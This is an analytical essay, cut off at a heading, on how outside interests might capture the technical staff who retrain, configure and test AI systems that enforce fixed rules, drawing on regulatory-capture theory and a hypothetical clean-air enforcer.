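# Regulatory Capture of the Technical Staff Who Maintain AI Enforcers

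## AI enforcers and the people who maintain them

Regulatory capture occurs when an outside interest repeatedly diverts rules or their enforcement to its own benefit. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain why public agencies sometimes serve the industries they police. Nearly all of their work on it concerns human officials, who can be influenced through their careers, friendships and finances. Governments have since begun to hand parts of enforcement to software, which has none of these, but the people who retrain, configure and test the software can still be influenced in the same ways.

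No published study appears to measure regulatory capture among the technical staff who maintain AI enforcers. The evidence is indirect and consists of theory, findings on human officials, and a few cases where researchers looked at who held power after governments automated enforcement.

An AI enforcer is an AI system that decides, or largely decides, whether someone has broken fixed rules and what the consequences are. Its founding rules are the written rules and goals that its creators set it up to apply. The enforced parties are the firms, officials or citizens who must follow those rules. A maintainer is a person with the technical power to change how the system behaves by retraining, configuring, testing or updating it.

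Simpler automated enforcement systems have run for decades. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a Dutch speeding-fine system that began in 1990. Roadside cameras photograph number plates, police staff enter the data, and a central agency's computers issue and send the fines with no further human involvement. Ambitions for such systems have since grown. In 2025 Albania's government announced an AI "minister" for public procurement, arguing in part that software does not take bribes.

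### Rules that might last for millions of years

Some writers expect AI to hold rules fixed for far longer than any human institution has. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the fullest argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they think people could store a detailed specification of values without loss and build institutions out of AI systems that pursue those values faithfully until something outside stops them. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they think it could last for at least millions of years. They argue that this is feasible but say much less about whether anyone would want to do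 it.

The storage part of the argument is the firmest. If data is stored in many copies and read by majority vote, the chance that scattered random damage flips the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computation can be protected the same way, by running each step on several machines and carrying the most common output forward. Because errors fall exponentially while the hardware needed grows only linearly, the total number of operations must grow in proportion to *w* log *w* to keep the overall error rate constant for a computation of *w* operations, which is manageable even for a huge *w*. Keeping copies in many places protects against fires and earthquakes.

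Reliable storage is not enough to keep an AI enforcer's values stable. The system has to learn about a changing world to enforce rules in it, and learning might shift its values even if the hardware processes every bit correctly. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose to keep checking later systems against the original. When a new kind of question or a high-stakes decision comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI judge, which has had no chance to drift, gives it the facts it needs and asks for a ruling. Because the way the facts are summarised can sway the ruling, the institution starts several copies, briefs each one differently and lets them discuss the case, including how to brief further copies.

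Other AI systems would do the day-to-day work. Systems that need little background would be reset often to a well-tested state. If a system needs long experience, it would work under supervisors that have accumulated less of it, which might not be able to judge every action but could block a catastrophic one. A majority vote among many slightly different systems would cancel out random drift.

The philosopher William MacAskill condenses the scheme in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that wants to entrench a constitution. It would:

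1. align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has enforcement of it as its goal;
2. give that AGI the means to enforce, either by letting it run the country or by designing all military and police AI to obey the constitution and listen to the AGI in disputes;
3. store copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) in several places;
4. reload the original AGI to check that the AGIs in charge of compliance still hold to their original goals as they learn.

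MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means. Americans now have to ask the Supreme Court instead. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary from Forethought, he adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive.

MacAskill thinks such institutions are likely enough to be worth steering, but he is not confident that they will come about. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of their case against drift than of their case on storage. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

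### Where people come back in

Finnveden and colleagues note that coups often succeed because essential supporters of a state, such as the army, launch them or let them happen. They argue that an institution could prevent this by giving every critical function to aligned AI. An institution that did so completely would have no human maintainers for outsiders to capture.

That is far beyond anything a government could set up soon. Finnveden and colleagues expect stability to come gradually, and suggest that an actor might first secure a few decades of it and extend it later. During those decades, people will patch the software, replace sensors, correct mistakes and add any amendments the legislature passes. Some of that work is unavoidable, and all of it requires the power to change what the system does.

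The check against the original compares a later system's goals with those of a stored copy, so it covers only part of what those people can change. Somebody still picks the copy that counts as the original, decides when to run the comparison and prepares the facts for it. Much of what settles a case also lies outside the model. If an engineer sets a pollution sensor to read low, the working system will find no violation even if it still follows its founding rules, and neither will the reloaded original, because both get the same false reading.

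This is an inference from the design, and nobody has observed it. Finnveden and colleagues' idea of briefing several copies differently would catch some of it, as long as no single group of maintainers controlled all the briefings. But the gap matters for capture because an AI enforcer might be incorruptible while the people who change it are not. An outside interest that wants lenient enforcement would then have little reason to target the AI instead of its maintainers.

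### How automation moved discretion to the designers

The idea that the people who build a system gain power is older than modern AI and is based on observation. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who deal with citizens face to face, effectively make policy because so much depends on how they treat each case. Bovens and Zouridis followed two Dutch agencies in which these officials almost disappeared.

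Officials at one agency that awarded student grants used to estimate parents' incomes by judgement, and had given a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. By the early 1980s the allocating officer did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986 the computer decided alone, and a person looked at the application only if the student objected.

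Traffic fines changed in the same way. Before 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge heard the remaining cases. Afterwards, the fine depended only on how far the driver had exceeded the limit, and the prosecutor could not reduce it even if the driver proved that the road sign was missing.

Bovens and Zouridis call the result a "system-level bureaucracy", an organisation in which system designers have replaced case managers as the backbone and no official handles routine cases. They credit it with removing officials' prejudices from decisions on grants and fines, and they cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. But discretion moved to the designers, who choose the definitions, settle what vague terms mean and decide which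 databases to link. In the student-grant system, designers coded the rules on travel expenses according to one reading, which the administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis ask, "Who checks the developers and their systems?", and they found no good answer in either agency.

They limit the claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and they expect the shift to come most easily where the law has an if-then form. They leave open whether the claim extends to work like teaching or policing. An AI enforcer that applies fixed rules to many similar cases falls well within those limits.

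In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that by 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions, and that they decided some 90% of the 11 million tax returns citizens file each year. The content of the decision rules in both systems was "virtually untraceable". Even the IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process, because the software had grown through years of additions.

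A small team of developers at the agency that collects traffic fines worked in a separate building from the main operation and proposed changes to it. The team had no formal authority but steered much of the software's development. Zouridis and colleagues conclude that developers' discretion seems to have grown since 2000. Developers decide which data the systems use, which systems connect, and which legal loopholes to repair or accept.

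However, ministers and senior managers still have to approve each new application or link, so the formal structure of authority has not changed. Zouridis and colleagues say more empirical research is needed on how much that approval restrains developers in practice.

The legal scholar Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code, usually without meaning to. Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to decide claims for Medicaid, food stamps and welfare. It issued hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and she traces many of them to programmers who had mistranslated hundreds of rules. The state's error rate on food stamps rose from about 2.93% before the launch to 7.42% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48%.

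Some of the causes Citron gives are mundane. Code handles yes-or-no questions well but long chains of exceptions badly. Federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps but allows six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions that refer to still others, so a programmer may be tempted to code only the three-month limit. People who know both the policy and the software are scarce and expensive. Colorado also divided the work in a way that may well recur with AI enforcers. A private vendor, EDS, built and ran the system's engine, while state programmers wrote and maintained the decision tables that held the policy.

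The Colorado and Dutch cases show that a person who edits the code can effectively change the law without a legislative vote. They are not evidence of capture, and the accounts report no bribery of the programmers. Citron suspects that Colorado's invalid rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had been less catastrophic. Someone who distorted rules on purpose would presumably try to make the failure less noticeable.

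### A clean-air law, 400 plants and 30 maintainers

Suppose a country passes a clean-air law that sets emission limits for 400 industrial plants, and an AI enforcer applies it. Sensors in each chimney send it readings around the clock. When a reading exceeds the limit, the AI enforcer reads the plant's logs and the operator's explanation, decides whether there was a violation, and issues a fine or closes the case. The law's limits, permitted exceptions and scale of fines are the founding rules, and the 400 plants are the enforced parties.

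Thirty people maintain the system. Some work for the environment agency and others for a contractor. They write the updates, and the agency's director approves them.

If the agency builds its enforcer on a commercial AI model, the maintainers include more than these thirty people, because staff at the model's developer can also change its behaviour. That group may be small. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill agreed that only a few people, even at the leading AI companies, have primary responsibility for their models' personality.

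The thirty do not need to rewrite the law to change what happens to a plant.

| What a maintainer can alter | Example in the clean-air case |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | Relabel a batch of past emission spikes as equipment failures, so that the next version excuses more of them |
| Written instructions | Add a line telling the system to give operators the benefit of the doubt when a log is incomplete |
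| Thresholds | Raise the allowance for sensor error from 5% to 12%, so that a plant 10% over its limit no longer triggers a case |
| Exemption lists | Enter a plant as "under refit", which takes its emissions out of the count for six months |
| Test suites | Drop the night-time cases from the set that every new version has to pass |
| Which errors to fix | Repair the bug that fines plants twice and leave the one that misses short releases |
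| Timing of updates | Hold back a stricter version until the winter is over and the boilers are running less |

An entry on the exemption list helps one plant, while a new allowance for sensor error applies to all 400 at once. A lenient human inspector, by contrast, can favour only the plants she inspects.

Every change in the table could also be honest maintenance. An engineer who finds that a batch of sensors reads high has a good reason to raise the allowance to 12%, and a maintainer who is short of time has to leave some bugs unfixed. People outside a plant, including those living downwind of it, cannot tell an honest change from a bought one. In Colorado, even after years of repairs, people who received a wrong decision could not readily find out whether a badly coded rule or a mistake about their own circumstances had caused it.

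## What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as the result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards what the regulated industry wants, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This definition is meant to be stricter than the usage of critics, who often call an agency captured when its decisions please the industry it regulates. Capture can happen in the law as written or in the way officials apply it. Whatever a maintainer does to an AI enforcer falls under application.

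One diverted decision is not capture, but nobody has settled how many are. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* (The Regulatory Review), the law professor Cary Coglianese asks whether one slightly weakened rule or one skipped inspection would count, and finds no accepted standard for what to measure. Software makes this harder because one edit by a maintainer can change the outcome at every plant. The definition covers results as well as processes, so it seems right to count each decision the edit diverts and treat the edit as repeated diversion.

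Carpenter and Moss do not settle what the public interest is. They mention that it could be measured by what majorities and their representatives repeatedly vote for, or by what welfare economists would calculate from costs and benefits. They ask only that anyone who alleges capture give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. They also use the word "industry" loosely, accepting that unions or activists could distort regulation too. This broader use suits AI enforcers, which may enforce rules against officials or citizens as well as firms.

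Intent is the hardest part to establish. An industry may benefit from regulation through coincidence, mistakes or bureaucratic drift (a gradual change in how an agency applies its rules), or because a good rule happens to suit it. Carpenter and Moss count none of these as capture. They require the industry to knowingly push regulation away from the public interest, but the regulator need not know this is happening. An engineer could come to see emission spikes as the plants do and loosen the system in good faith, and this would still be capture if the plants had set out to bring it about.

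### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss turn the definition into three things that anyone who claims capture should provide:

1. a model of the public interest that someone could prove wrong;
2. evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry acted, and intended, to produce the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

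They call all three together the gold standard, and they ask scholars who can show only one or two to be careful about what they claim. One of their examples is a much-quoted letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have long cited the letter as evidence of capture, but it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and is not direct evidence that the commission did what he expected.

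In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach calls the definition exceptionally demanding and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. He reads one footnote as an admission of this. In it, Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry into the US airline market, as probably the closest case, but they think that even there proof of the airlines' intent and action "remains elusive". Wallach also complains that some of the book's other contributors ignore the standard. One infers capture at the Department of Transportation from an industry's sustained involvement and consistent influence, without stating what the public interest required. Wallach suspects that people keep using the word "capture" because it is useful in argument. Someone who calls an agency captured no longer has to explain why its policy is bad, and can dismiss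 the policy's defenders as tools of the industry.

Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, makes a related complaint in *Corralling Capture*, where he calls the idea "much-abused". He argues that any claim of capture depends on a guess about what regulation would have looked like without it, and that people can present virtually any policy as serving the public. He finds little solid evidence for the classic kind of capture, in which well-organised interests systematically beat scattered ones.

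Under a looser standard, almost any regulation could look like capture. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, points out that all regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find them. Which winners look suspicious then depends on the observer's politics. Coglianese notes that people on the left see capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while people on the right see it in strict laws that burden small firms.

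At least one well-known case of capture did not hold up when scholars re-examined it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and later scholars concluded that established broadcasters had captured the commission to keep competitors out. According to Wallach, Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the historical record and found that radio engineers, manufacturers and amateurs had also opposed widening the band. The broadcasters were split, and some were among the strongest supporters of widening it. Carpenter and Moss concede that their test may miss some real capture, but they think finding capture where there is none is a far more common mistake.

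This defence is persuasive for famous decisions that historians can check, but weaker for work like a maintainer's. Engstrom worries less about formal rulemaking, where US agencies must give public notice and invite comment, than about small enforcement decisions. These include decisions not to enforce, which courts have long declined to review. The Justice Department, for example, often decides whether to join fraud suits that private parties bring under the False Claims Act. Until Engstrom built the first large dataset of these suits, even congressional overseers had no overall view of the department's role. He suggests that scholars may have looked for capture in the wrong place. A maintainer who changes a threshold or drops a test makes a similarly small and obscure decision, so the shortage of proven cases is weak evidence that maintainers would be safe from capture.

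### How much harm, and in which direction

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still gains from regulation, though less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new regime. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the book, expresses the boundary as a formula. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that makes a regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* ≥ η. Capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* < η.

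Suppose the clean-air law prevents $100 million of illness a year, costs $60 million, and only has to break even, so η is zero. The boundary is then $40 million. If the plants get settings that cause $10 million of extra illness, capture is weak and the government should repair the system. If the extra illness costs $50 million, the country would do better to scrap the law or start again.

The number of maintainers who serve the plants does not directly determine whether capture is weak or strong. If clean air were worth $1 billion a year, capture might still be weak even with all thirty working for the plants. If the law was barely worth having to begin with, one altered setting could make capture strong. Moss and Carpenter expect far-reaching capture and strong capture to usually go together in practice, and they suspect both are rare. They think only strong capture justifies getting rid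 of a regime. That remedy would be hard to use against the kind of institution Finnveden and colleagues describe, which its founders build so that nobody can repeal it.

Capture can also make regulation tighter or looser. George Stigler, whose economic theory shaped the field, and many who followed him worried about entry barriers, rules that established firms obtain to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms make regulation less strict or less costly for themselves than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. They think industry now probably pushes for less regulation considerably more often than for more.

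A maintainer could produce either corrosive capture or an entry barrier. Raising the allowance for sensor error would be corrosive capture if the plants had brought it about. To build an entry barrier, a maintainer could tell the system to discount explanations from any plant with less than five years of records. The 400 existing plants would hardly be affected, but new ones would pay more fines. Most plants seem more likely to seek corrosive capture, since they already face the rules and want fewer fines.

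### Founding rules as the yardstick

Capture of an AI enforcer can be measured against its founding rules, which are more definite than the public interest. Carpenter makes a similar suggestion in ProMarket, where he proposes looking for the public interest in statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Capture then happens when special interests shape policy to suit industry at the expense of statutory intent. Lessig (2013), in *Institutional Corruption Defined*, goes further and defines corruption as influence that diverts an institution from its own purpose, whatever that is. By this definition, the Mafia can be corrupted as well as the Church.

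Founding rules make it easier to say what counts as diversion. If the limit is 100 units and a maintainer has set the system to ignore accurate readings of 110, enforcement has departed from the rule, whatever anyone thinks of the limit. Diversion may also be easier to measure. Coglianese points out that people can observe lobbying but not influence, because nobody sees what the regulator would have done without the lobbying. An agency that kept the previous version of its software could run last month's cases through both versions and count the fines that only the earlier one imposed. That would provide much of the evidence needed for the second part of the standard of proof. The third part, the plants' intent and action, would be no easier to show.

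The drawback of judging capture by the founding rules is that some rules are bad. Suppose the law limits one solvent so strictly that plants switch to a more harmful one that the law does not mention. The plants persuade a maintainer to relax the limit, they go back to the old solvent, and their neighbours' health improves. This is capture by the standard of the founding rules but not by the standard of the public interest, because the public gained.

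Lessig accepts results like this. He says the *Washington Post* "corrupted" the Nixon presidency because its reporting made the administration less effective, and that the paper was right to do so. Law & Liberty's *Cleansing Our Institutions the Lessig Way*, a review of one of his books, cites his remark that people who condemn an institution may want to praise its corruption. He separates whether an influence corrupts an institution from whether anyone should stop it.

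The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the plants wrote the clean-air law to suit themselves, an AI enforcer that applied it perfectly would pass the founding-rules test, even though the industry had already captured the law. Founding rules also cannot separate weak capture from strong, since that depends on costs and benefits to the public. They are the better test of whether a maintainer has diverted enforcement. A maintainer who secretly bends a bad rule has taken a decision that belongs to the legislature, even if the result is good. But judging how much the diversion matters still requires a view of the public interest.

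### Four changes to the clean-air enforcer

Suppose a plant reports that its sensor reads high in freezing weather, and a maintainer confirms this and corrects the reading. The correction isn't capture, even though the plant asked for it and gained from it, because it ended wrongful fines caused by an honest error and brought enforcement closer to the founding rules. If the plant had paid the maintainer $500 to make the same correction, that would be bribery, but it still wouldn't be capture, because the repair didn't divert enforcement from those rules.

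Such reports are worth having. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss 2012) describes programmes, run by the US Federal Aviation Administration since 1975, that waive penalties for airlines and staff who report their own safety problems. The programmes have produced about 900,000 reports, and government auditors found that the information was not available in any other way. Reiss does not claim that the programmes caused the fall in fatal accidents, because too much else changed.

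She also describes a close relationship at the same agency that went wrong. An FAA inspector apparently warned of fatigue cracks in Southwest Airlines planes as early as 2003, but the agency did nothing because one of its senior inspectors was close to the airline's management. Staff also told Southwest about inspections in advance. Reiss concludes that collaboration and capture differ only in degree or in how they turn out. But the Southwest case is easier to classify by the agency's own rules, since officials knowingly let the airline fly problematic planes.

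Suppose the maintainers are short of time and repair every error that plants report but no others. Each repair is correct, but together the repairs shift enforcement in the plants' favour, because plants report the errors that cost them money and have little reason to report releases that the system misses. If the system starts the year with 100 errors of each kind, and the maintainers fix 80 of the errors that cost plants money, it ends the year with 20 errors against the plants and 100 in their favour.

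This is still not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Each plant wanted to stop its own wrongful fines, and none of them set out to bias the system. The closest label is drift, although the plants' reports helped to cause it. It would become capture if the plants deliberately caused the bias. For example, their trade association might learn that the system misses short releases and flood the team with minor complaints to keep it from fixing that bug. The repair log would look much the same either way. This may be the most important of the four cases in practice, because it can begin without anyone behaving badly.

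The third change concerns the meaning of a word. Suppose the law allows higher emissions during "start-up". When the legislature passed it, plants fired up their boilers a few times a year. Now many start up every morning because they run only when wind and solar power fall short. A maintainer decides, on their own initiative, that the allowance should cover only a start after a week's shutdown, and updates the system's instructions.

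This is not capture, because no outside interest had a part in it. Whether it is faithful to the founding rules is less clear, since a daily start-up is still a start-up in the ordinary sense. If a court rejects the new reading, as happened with the Dutch student grants, the maintainer has made an honest error. If the team makes dozens of such updates and the system ends up enforcing something the legislature never meant, it has drifted without outside influence. It could be capture if the plants had drafted the new definition and promoted it until the maintainers took it for common sense. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to influence that works through shared assumptions, which is very hard to prove.

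In the last case, the country's ruler orders an exemption and a maintainer enters it. In a similar case involving human officials, *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) reports that the Trump administration gave more than 180 industrial facilities a two-year reprieve from federal rules under the Clean Air Act after executives asked for it by email. If the founding rules let the ruler grant exemptions, the maintainer is following a lawful instruction and has not been captured, even though the plants may have captured the ruler.

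The ruler may also be doing what voters wanted. Wallach describes a chapter on mine-safety enforcement in the United States, where Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer argue that much of what critics call capture is pro-business policy that voters endorsed when they chose the government. Carpenter and Moss likewise think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when it comes through elected institutions than when an agency starts it.

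Sometimes the legality of the order is in dispute. Buckley, a former Justice Department lawyer who defended the Environmental Protection Agency's rules in court, describes the Clean Air Act exemptions as part of a pattern of executive overreach in *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026). Courts can also hold a government to a rule it no longer wants. Shepardson and Volcovici report in *U.S. court rejects EPA bid to ease regulations for coal-fired power plants* that a federal appeals court refused the agency's request to throw out its own 2024 limit on soot.

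If the ruler has no power to exempt plants, a maintainer who obeys an order to exempt one is diverting enforcement from the founding rules. The ruler then acts as the outside interest, and a series of such orders would fit the definition of capture. They fit it best where the founding rules bind officials as well as firms, because the rules then apply to the ruler too. The exemption list would look the same whether or not the order was lawful, so anyone judging the maintainer would also need to see the order and know whether the ruler had the power to give it.

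## Which interests stand to gain from a captured maintainer

Several outsiders might want a maintainer's help, including a ruler who orders an illegal exemption. Economists have a theory of which groups seek favours from the state and why some succeed, but it is about politicians, so only parts of it apply to the maintainers of AI enforcers.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the theory in 1971 in *The theory of economic regulation*. Many economists then assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. It is valuable because only the state can lawfully force people to hand over money or change how they do business. An industry can ask for four things:

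1. a subsidy in cash;
2. control over entry, so that new rivals need a licence or quota that they may not get;
3. rules that hold back substitutes or help complementary products, as when butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage bread;
4. fixed prices, which stop firms in the industry from undercutting each other.

Industries rarely favour cash subsidies, because newcomers can claim a share. Stigler's example is the quota on US oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more. By his account, the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, but refiners would have had to share it with anyone who opened a new refinery.

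The same reasoning applies to the favours a maintainer could grant. Established plants that could get either a larger allowance for sensor error or an exemption for boilers installed before 2020 should prefer the exemption. Like cash, the allowance would also go to new plants, whereas the exemption, like a quota, would exclude them.

In return for such favours, an industry gives a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. Firms can give money, lend an executive to run a fund-raising committee or employ the party's workers. They also spend money to win over other industries that the measure affects. Stigler expected some industries to fail to get what they wanted, because the smallest would find the process too expensive, and he noted that other industries can defend themselves.

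### Why ten plants might beat 20 million residents

Suppose the ten largest plants in the clean-air example want the allowance for sensor error to rise from 5% to 12%, and the other 390 have little to gain. The change saves each of the ten plants $5 million a year, or $50 million in all. The extra pollution costs each of the country's 20 million residents $4 a year in illness and lost work, or $80 million in all. The country ends up $30 million a year worse off, and residents who understood the change would reject it in a direct vote.

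Stigler's explanation of why such changes happen anyway begins with the time it takes to learn about them. A resident who spends an hour reading about sensor allowances has probably already lost more than $4 worth of time. Even if she learns about the change, she cannot vote on it separately, because elections are infrequent and each covers hundreds of issues. A politician who resists the plants gains few votes, while the plants may finance a rival.

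Residents would also struggle to act together. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in 1965, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Suppose a campaign to stop the change would cost $2 million, or only 10 cents per resident. Clean air reaches people whether or not they paid, so each resident does best by leaving the cost to others. If most do so, the campaign never starts.

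A campaign of the same size costs each of the ten plants $200,000. A plant might try to leave the cost to the others, but in a group this small they would notice. Any one plant could even pay the whole $2 million and still be $3 million ahead in the first year. The residents could outbid the plants if they could pool what clean air is worth to them. Stigler similarly says in a footnote that if people could sell their votes, the larger loss would defeat the smaller gain.

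Sam Peltzman, a former doctoral student of Stigler's, saw a small group win this way. In an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, he recalls working for President Nixon's economic advisers in 1970–71 on a plan to bring more competition to railways and trucking. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, but the shippers who stood to gain did not lobby for it. The Republican leader in the House of Representatives told the officials that most members had a few truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan died.

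That leader was Gerald Ford, who asked for the same reform as president a few years later. Congress eventually passed all of it. Peltzman's explanation is that inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and that bankrupt railways were costing Congress billions. The truckers were better organised, but that was not enough to protect their privileges once those privileges began to hurt politicians.

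### Why the plants would not get everything

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, corrected the picture of a single winner. As he describes Stigler's version, politics is like an auction in which the highest bidder gets the right to tax everyone else. His own version has a regulator who wants the largest possible majority, *M*:

*M* = *n* · *f* − (*N* − *n*) · *h*

Here *N* is the number of potential voters and *n* is the number who benefit from the regulation. The probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator is *f*, and the probability that anyone else opposes the regulator is *h*. Each extra dollar the beneficiaries gain adds less support than the last, while each extra dollar the others lose adds more opposition. The regulator shifts money to the beneficiaries until the support from one more dollar equals the opposition it causes. That happens before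 the beneficiaries have got all they could, so even a group that receives every benefit gets less than it would like.

Invented figures for the clean-air case show how this works. They assume that a politician who needs votes sets the allowance directly.

| Change in the allowance | Votes gained with the plants' support | Votes lost among residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 5% to 8% | 60,000 | 10,000 |
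| From 8% to 12% | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| From 12% to 15% | 25,000 | 70,000 |

The politician stops at 12%, although the plants would prefer 15%. Peltzman adds that a regulator will also exploit differences within each group, so some consumers can gain and some producers can lose. For example, the politician might keep the 5% allowance for one plant next to the capital because people there would complain the most.

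Peltzman checked the idea against US air fares. Long flights cost less per mile to operate than short ones. In 1968 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated fares, passed on only part of this saving to long-distance passengers and spread the rest across all fares, as he expected of a regulator who wanted broad support. By 1974 the board had moved to fares based on cost and the pattern had disappeared. Peltzman admitted that his model could not explain the change.

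### How strong Stigler's evidence was

In the first of his two statistical tests, Stigler compared the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks competed less. The railways' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the railway.

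He also tested whether states licensed an occupation earlier where it had more members and where more of them lived in cities. He looked at 11 occupations, including barbers and dentists. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he said the results were not robust.

Carrigan and Coglianese argue that both patterns also fit a government that serves the public. Long rail hauls are common in sparsely populated areas, where heavy trucks put fewer people at risk. States where an occupation was large and urban may have licensed it early because customers there most needed protection.

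Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, makes a more basic objection in Lancieri and colleagues' collection. Stigler wrote in 1975 that researchers should deduce a policy's intended goals from its effects, which Carpenter calls logically incorrect. In a 2004 mathematical paper, Carpenter showed that a neutral regulator can favour large, old firms because having more data on them makes it less uncertain about them. He reports that this model fits the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's theory does.

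Carpenter's objection applies especially to an AI enforcer. A system with ten years of logs from one plant and two months from another might reasonably accept the older plant's explanation of an odd reading and fine the newer plant. The effect on newcomers would be much the same as if a maintainer had set the system to discount short records, even though no plant had arranged it.

In The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation*, Coglianese also objects that Stigler treated "the industry" as one actor and the state as another. Stigler barely distinguished the legislators who write a law from the officials who apply it. Later events also contradicted his theory. The United States removed much of its control over entry and prices in trucking and airlines within about a decade, and in the 1970s it adopted environmental rules that industry opposed.

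Peltzman accepts much of this in his essay. He thinks industries often resist a new regulation, perhaps more often than they seek one, but usually play a prominent part in running it once it exists. The second point is more relevant to maintainers. The 400 plants may well have fought the clean-air law, but the maintainers' work starts after it has passed.

### What maintainers want instead of votes

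A state that uses an AI enforcer relies on people with different interests. The environment minister may want strict enforcement to please voters, while the agency's director wants to avoid a scandal, the contractor wants a new contract and an engineer wants a promotion. An outsider needs to win over only enough of them to change one of the enforcer's settings and get the change approved.

The plants have the same advantage over the residents when the decision moves from a politician to a maintainer, because they still know what the allowance is worth to them and can still organise easily. Maintainers have no election campaigns to finance, but the plants can influence them through their careers, employers and budgets.

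Peltzman assumed for simplicity that money matters to a regulator only as a way to reduce opposition. He noted that a more general model could also count money, including later employment, as a direct benefit to the regulator. A model of maintainers would have to start from that more general version. Stigler guessed that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so a firm can reward a politician by sending work to his practice, whereas it would have to bribe a politician who was a doctor. Software engineers are closer to lawyers than to doctors, since most large firms can find work for one.

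Maintainers also want to avoid trouble. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who became executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, describes how he stopped asking why regulators impose such costly rules and started asking what burdens the rules place on regulators. He lists the consequences of making a mistake, the expense of enforcement and the political trouble caused by upsetting a legislator. Simple, uniform rules limit the first two, even if they are expensive for everyone else.

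Plants could get a more lenient setting without offering the maintainers anything, just by making the strict one more trouble to keep. If they send the team 300 complaints a month about sensor errors, for example, raising the allowance for sensor error to 12% would end most of the complaints.

Career incentives can also push towards harsher enforcement. Yandle observes that if an agency's lawyers and economists can raise their lifetime earnings by bringing cases against an industry, they will tend to bring them. An engineer who wants a reputation for catching polluters could have a similar reason to make the system stricter.

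Maintainers would probably also differ from Stigler's politicians in how they treat small firms, which often get more than their share of political favours. Stigler found that under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%. Maintainers don't need the political support of many small firms, so their favours would probably go mainly to the largest ones, which have more jobs to offer and more staff to deal with maintainers.

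The other concerns what limits the favours. In Peltzman's model the regulator stops granting them when residents become too angry. Residents can't vote a maintainer out, so the limit has to come from supervisors, courts or the maintainer's own conscience. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that economic models like Stigler's leave conscience out, although many officials join an agency because they believe in its mission. Some maintainers surely take their jobs for the same reason.

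Fixed founding rules might also make maintainers a more attractive target. The plants can lobby the legislature for a higher limit if it can easily amend the clean-air law. If nobody can amend the law, they have more reason to try to influence the people who apply it. This follows from treating regulation as a market, but nobody has tested it.

### The candidates

The following claims about what each group would want and could offer are inferred partly from the theory and partly by analogy with cases involving human officials.

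#### Enforced parties

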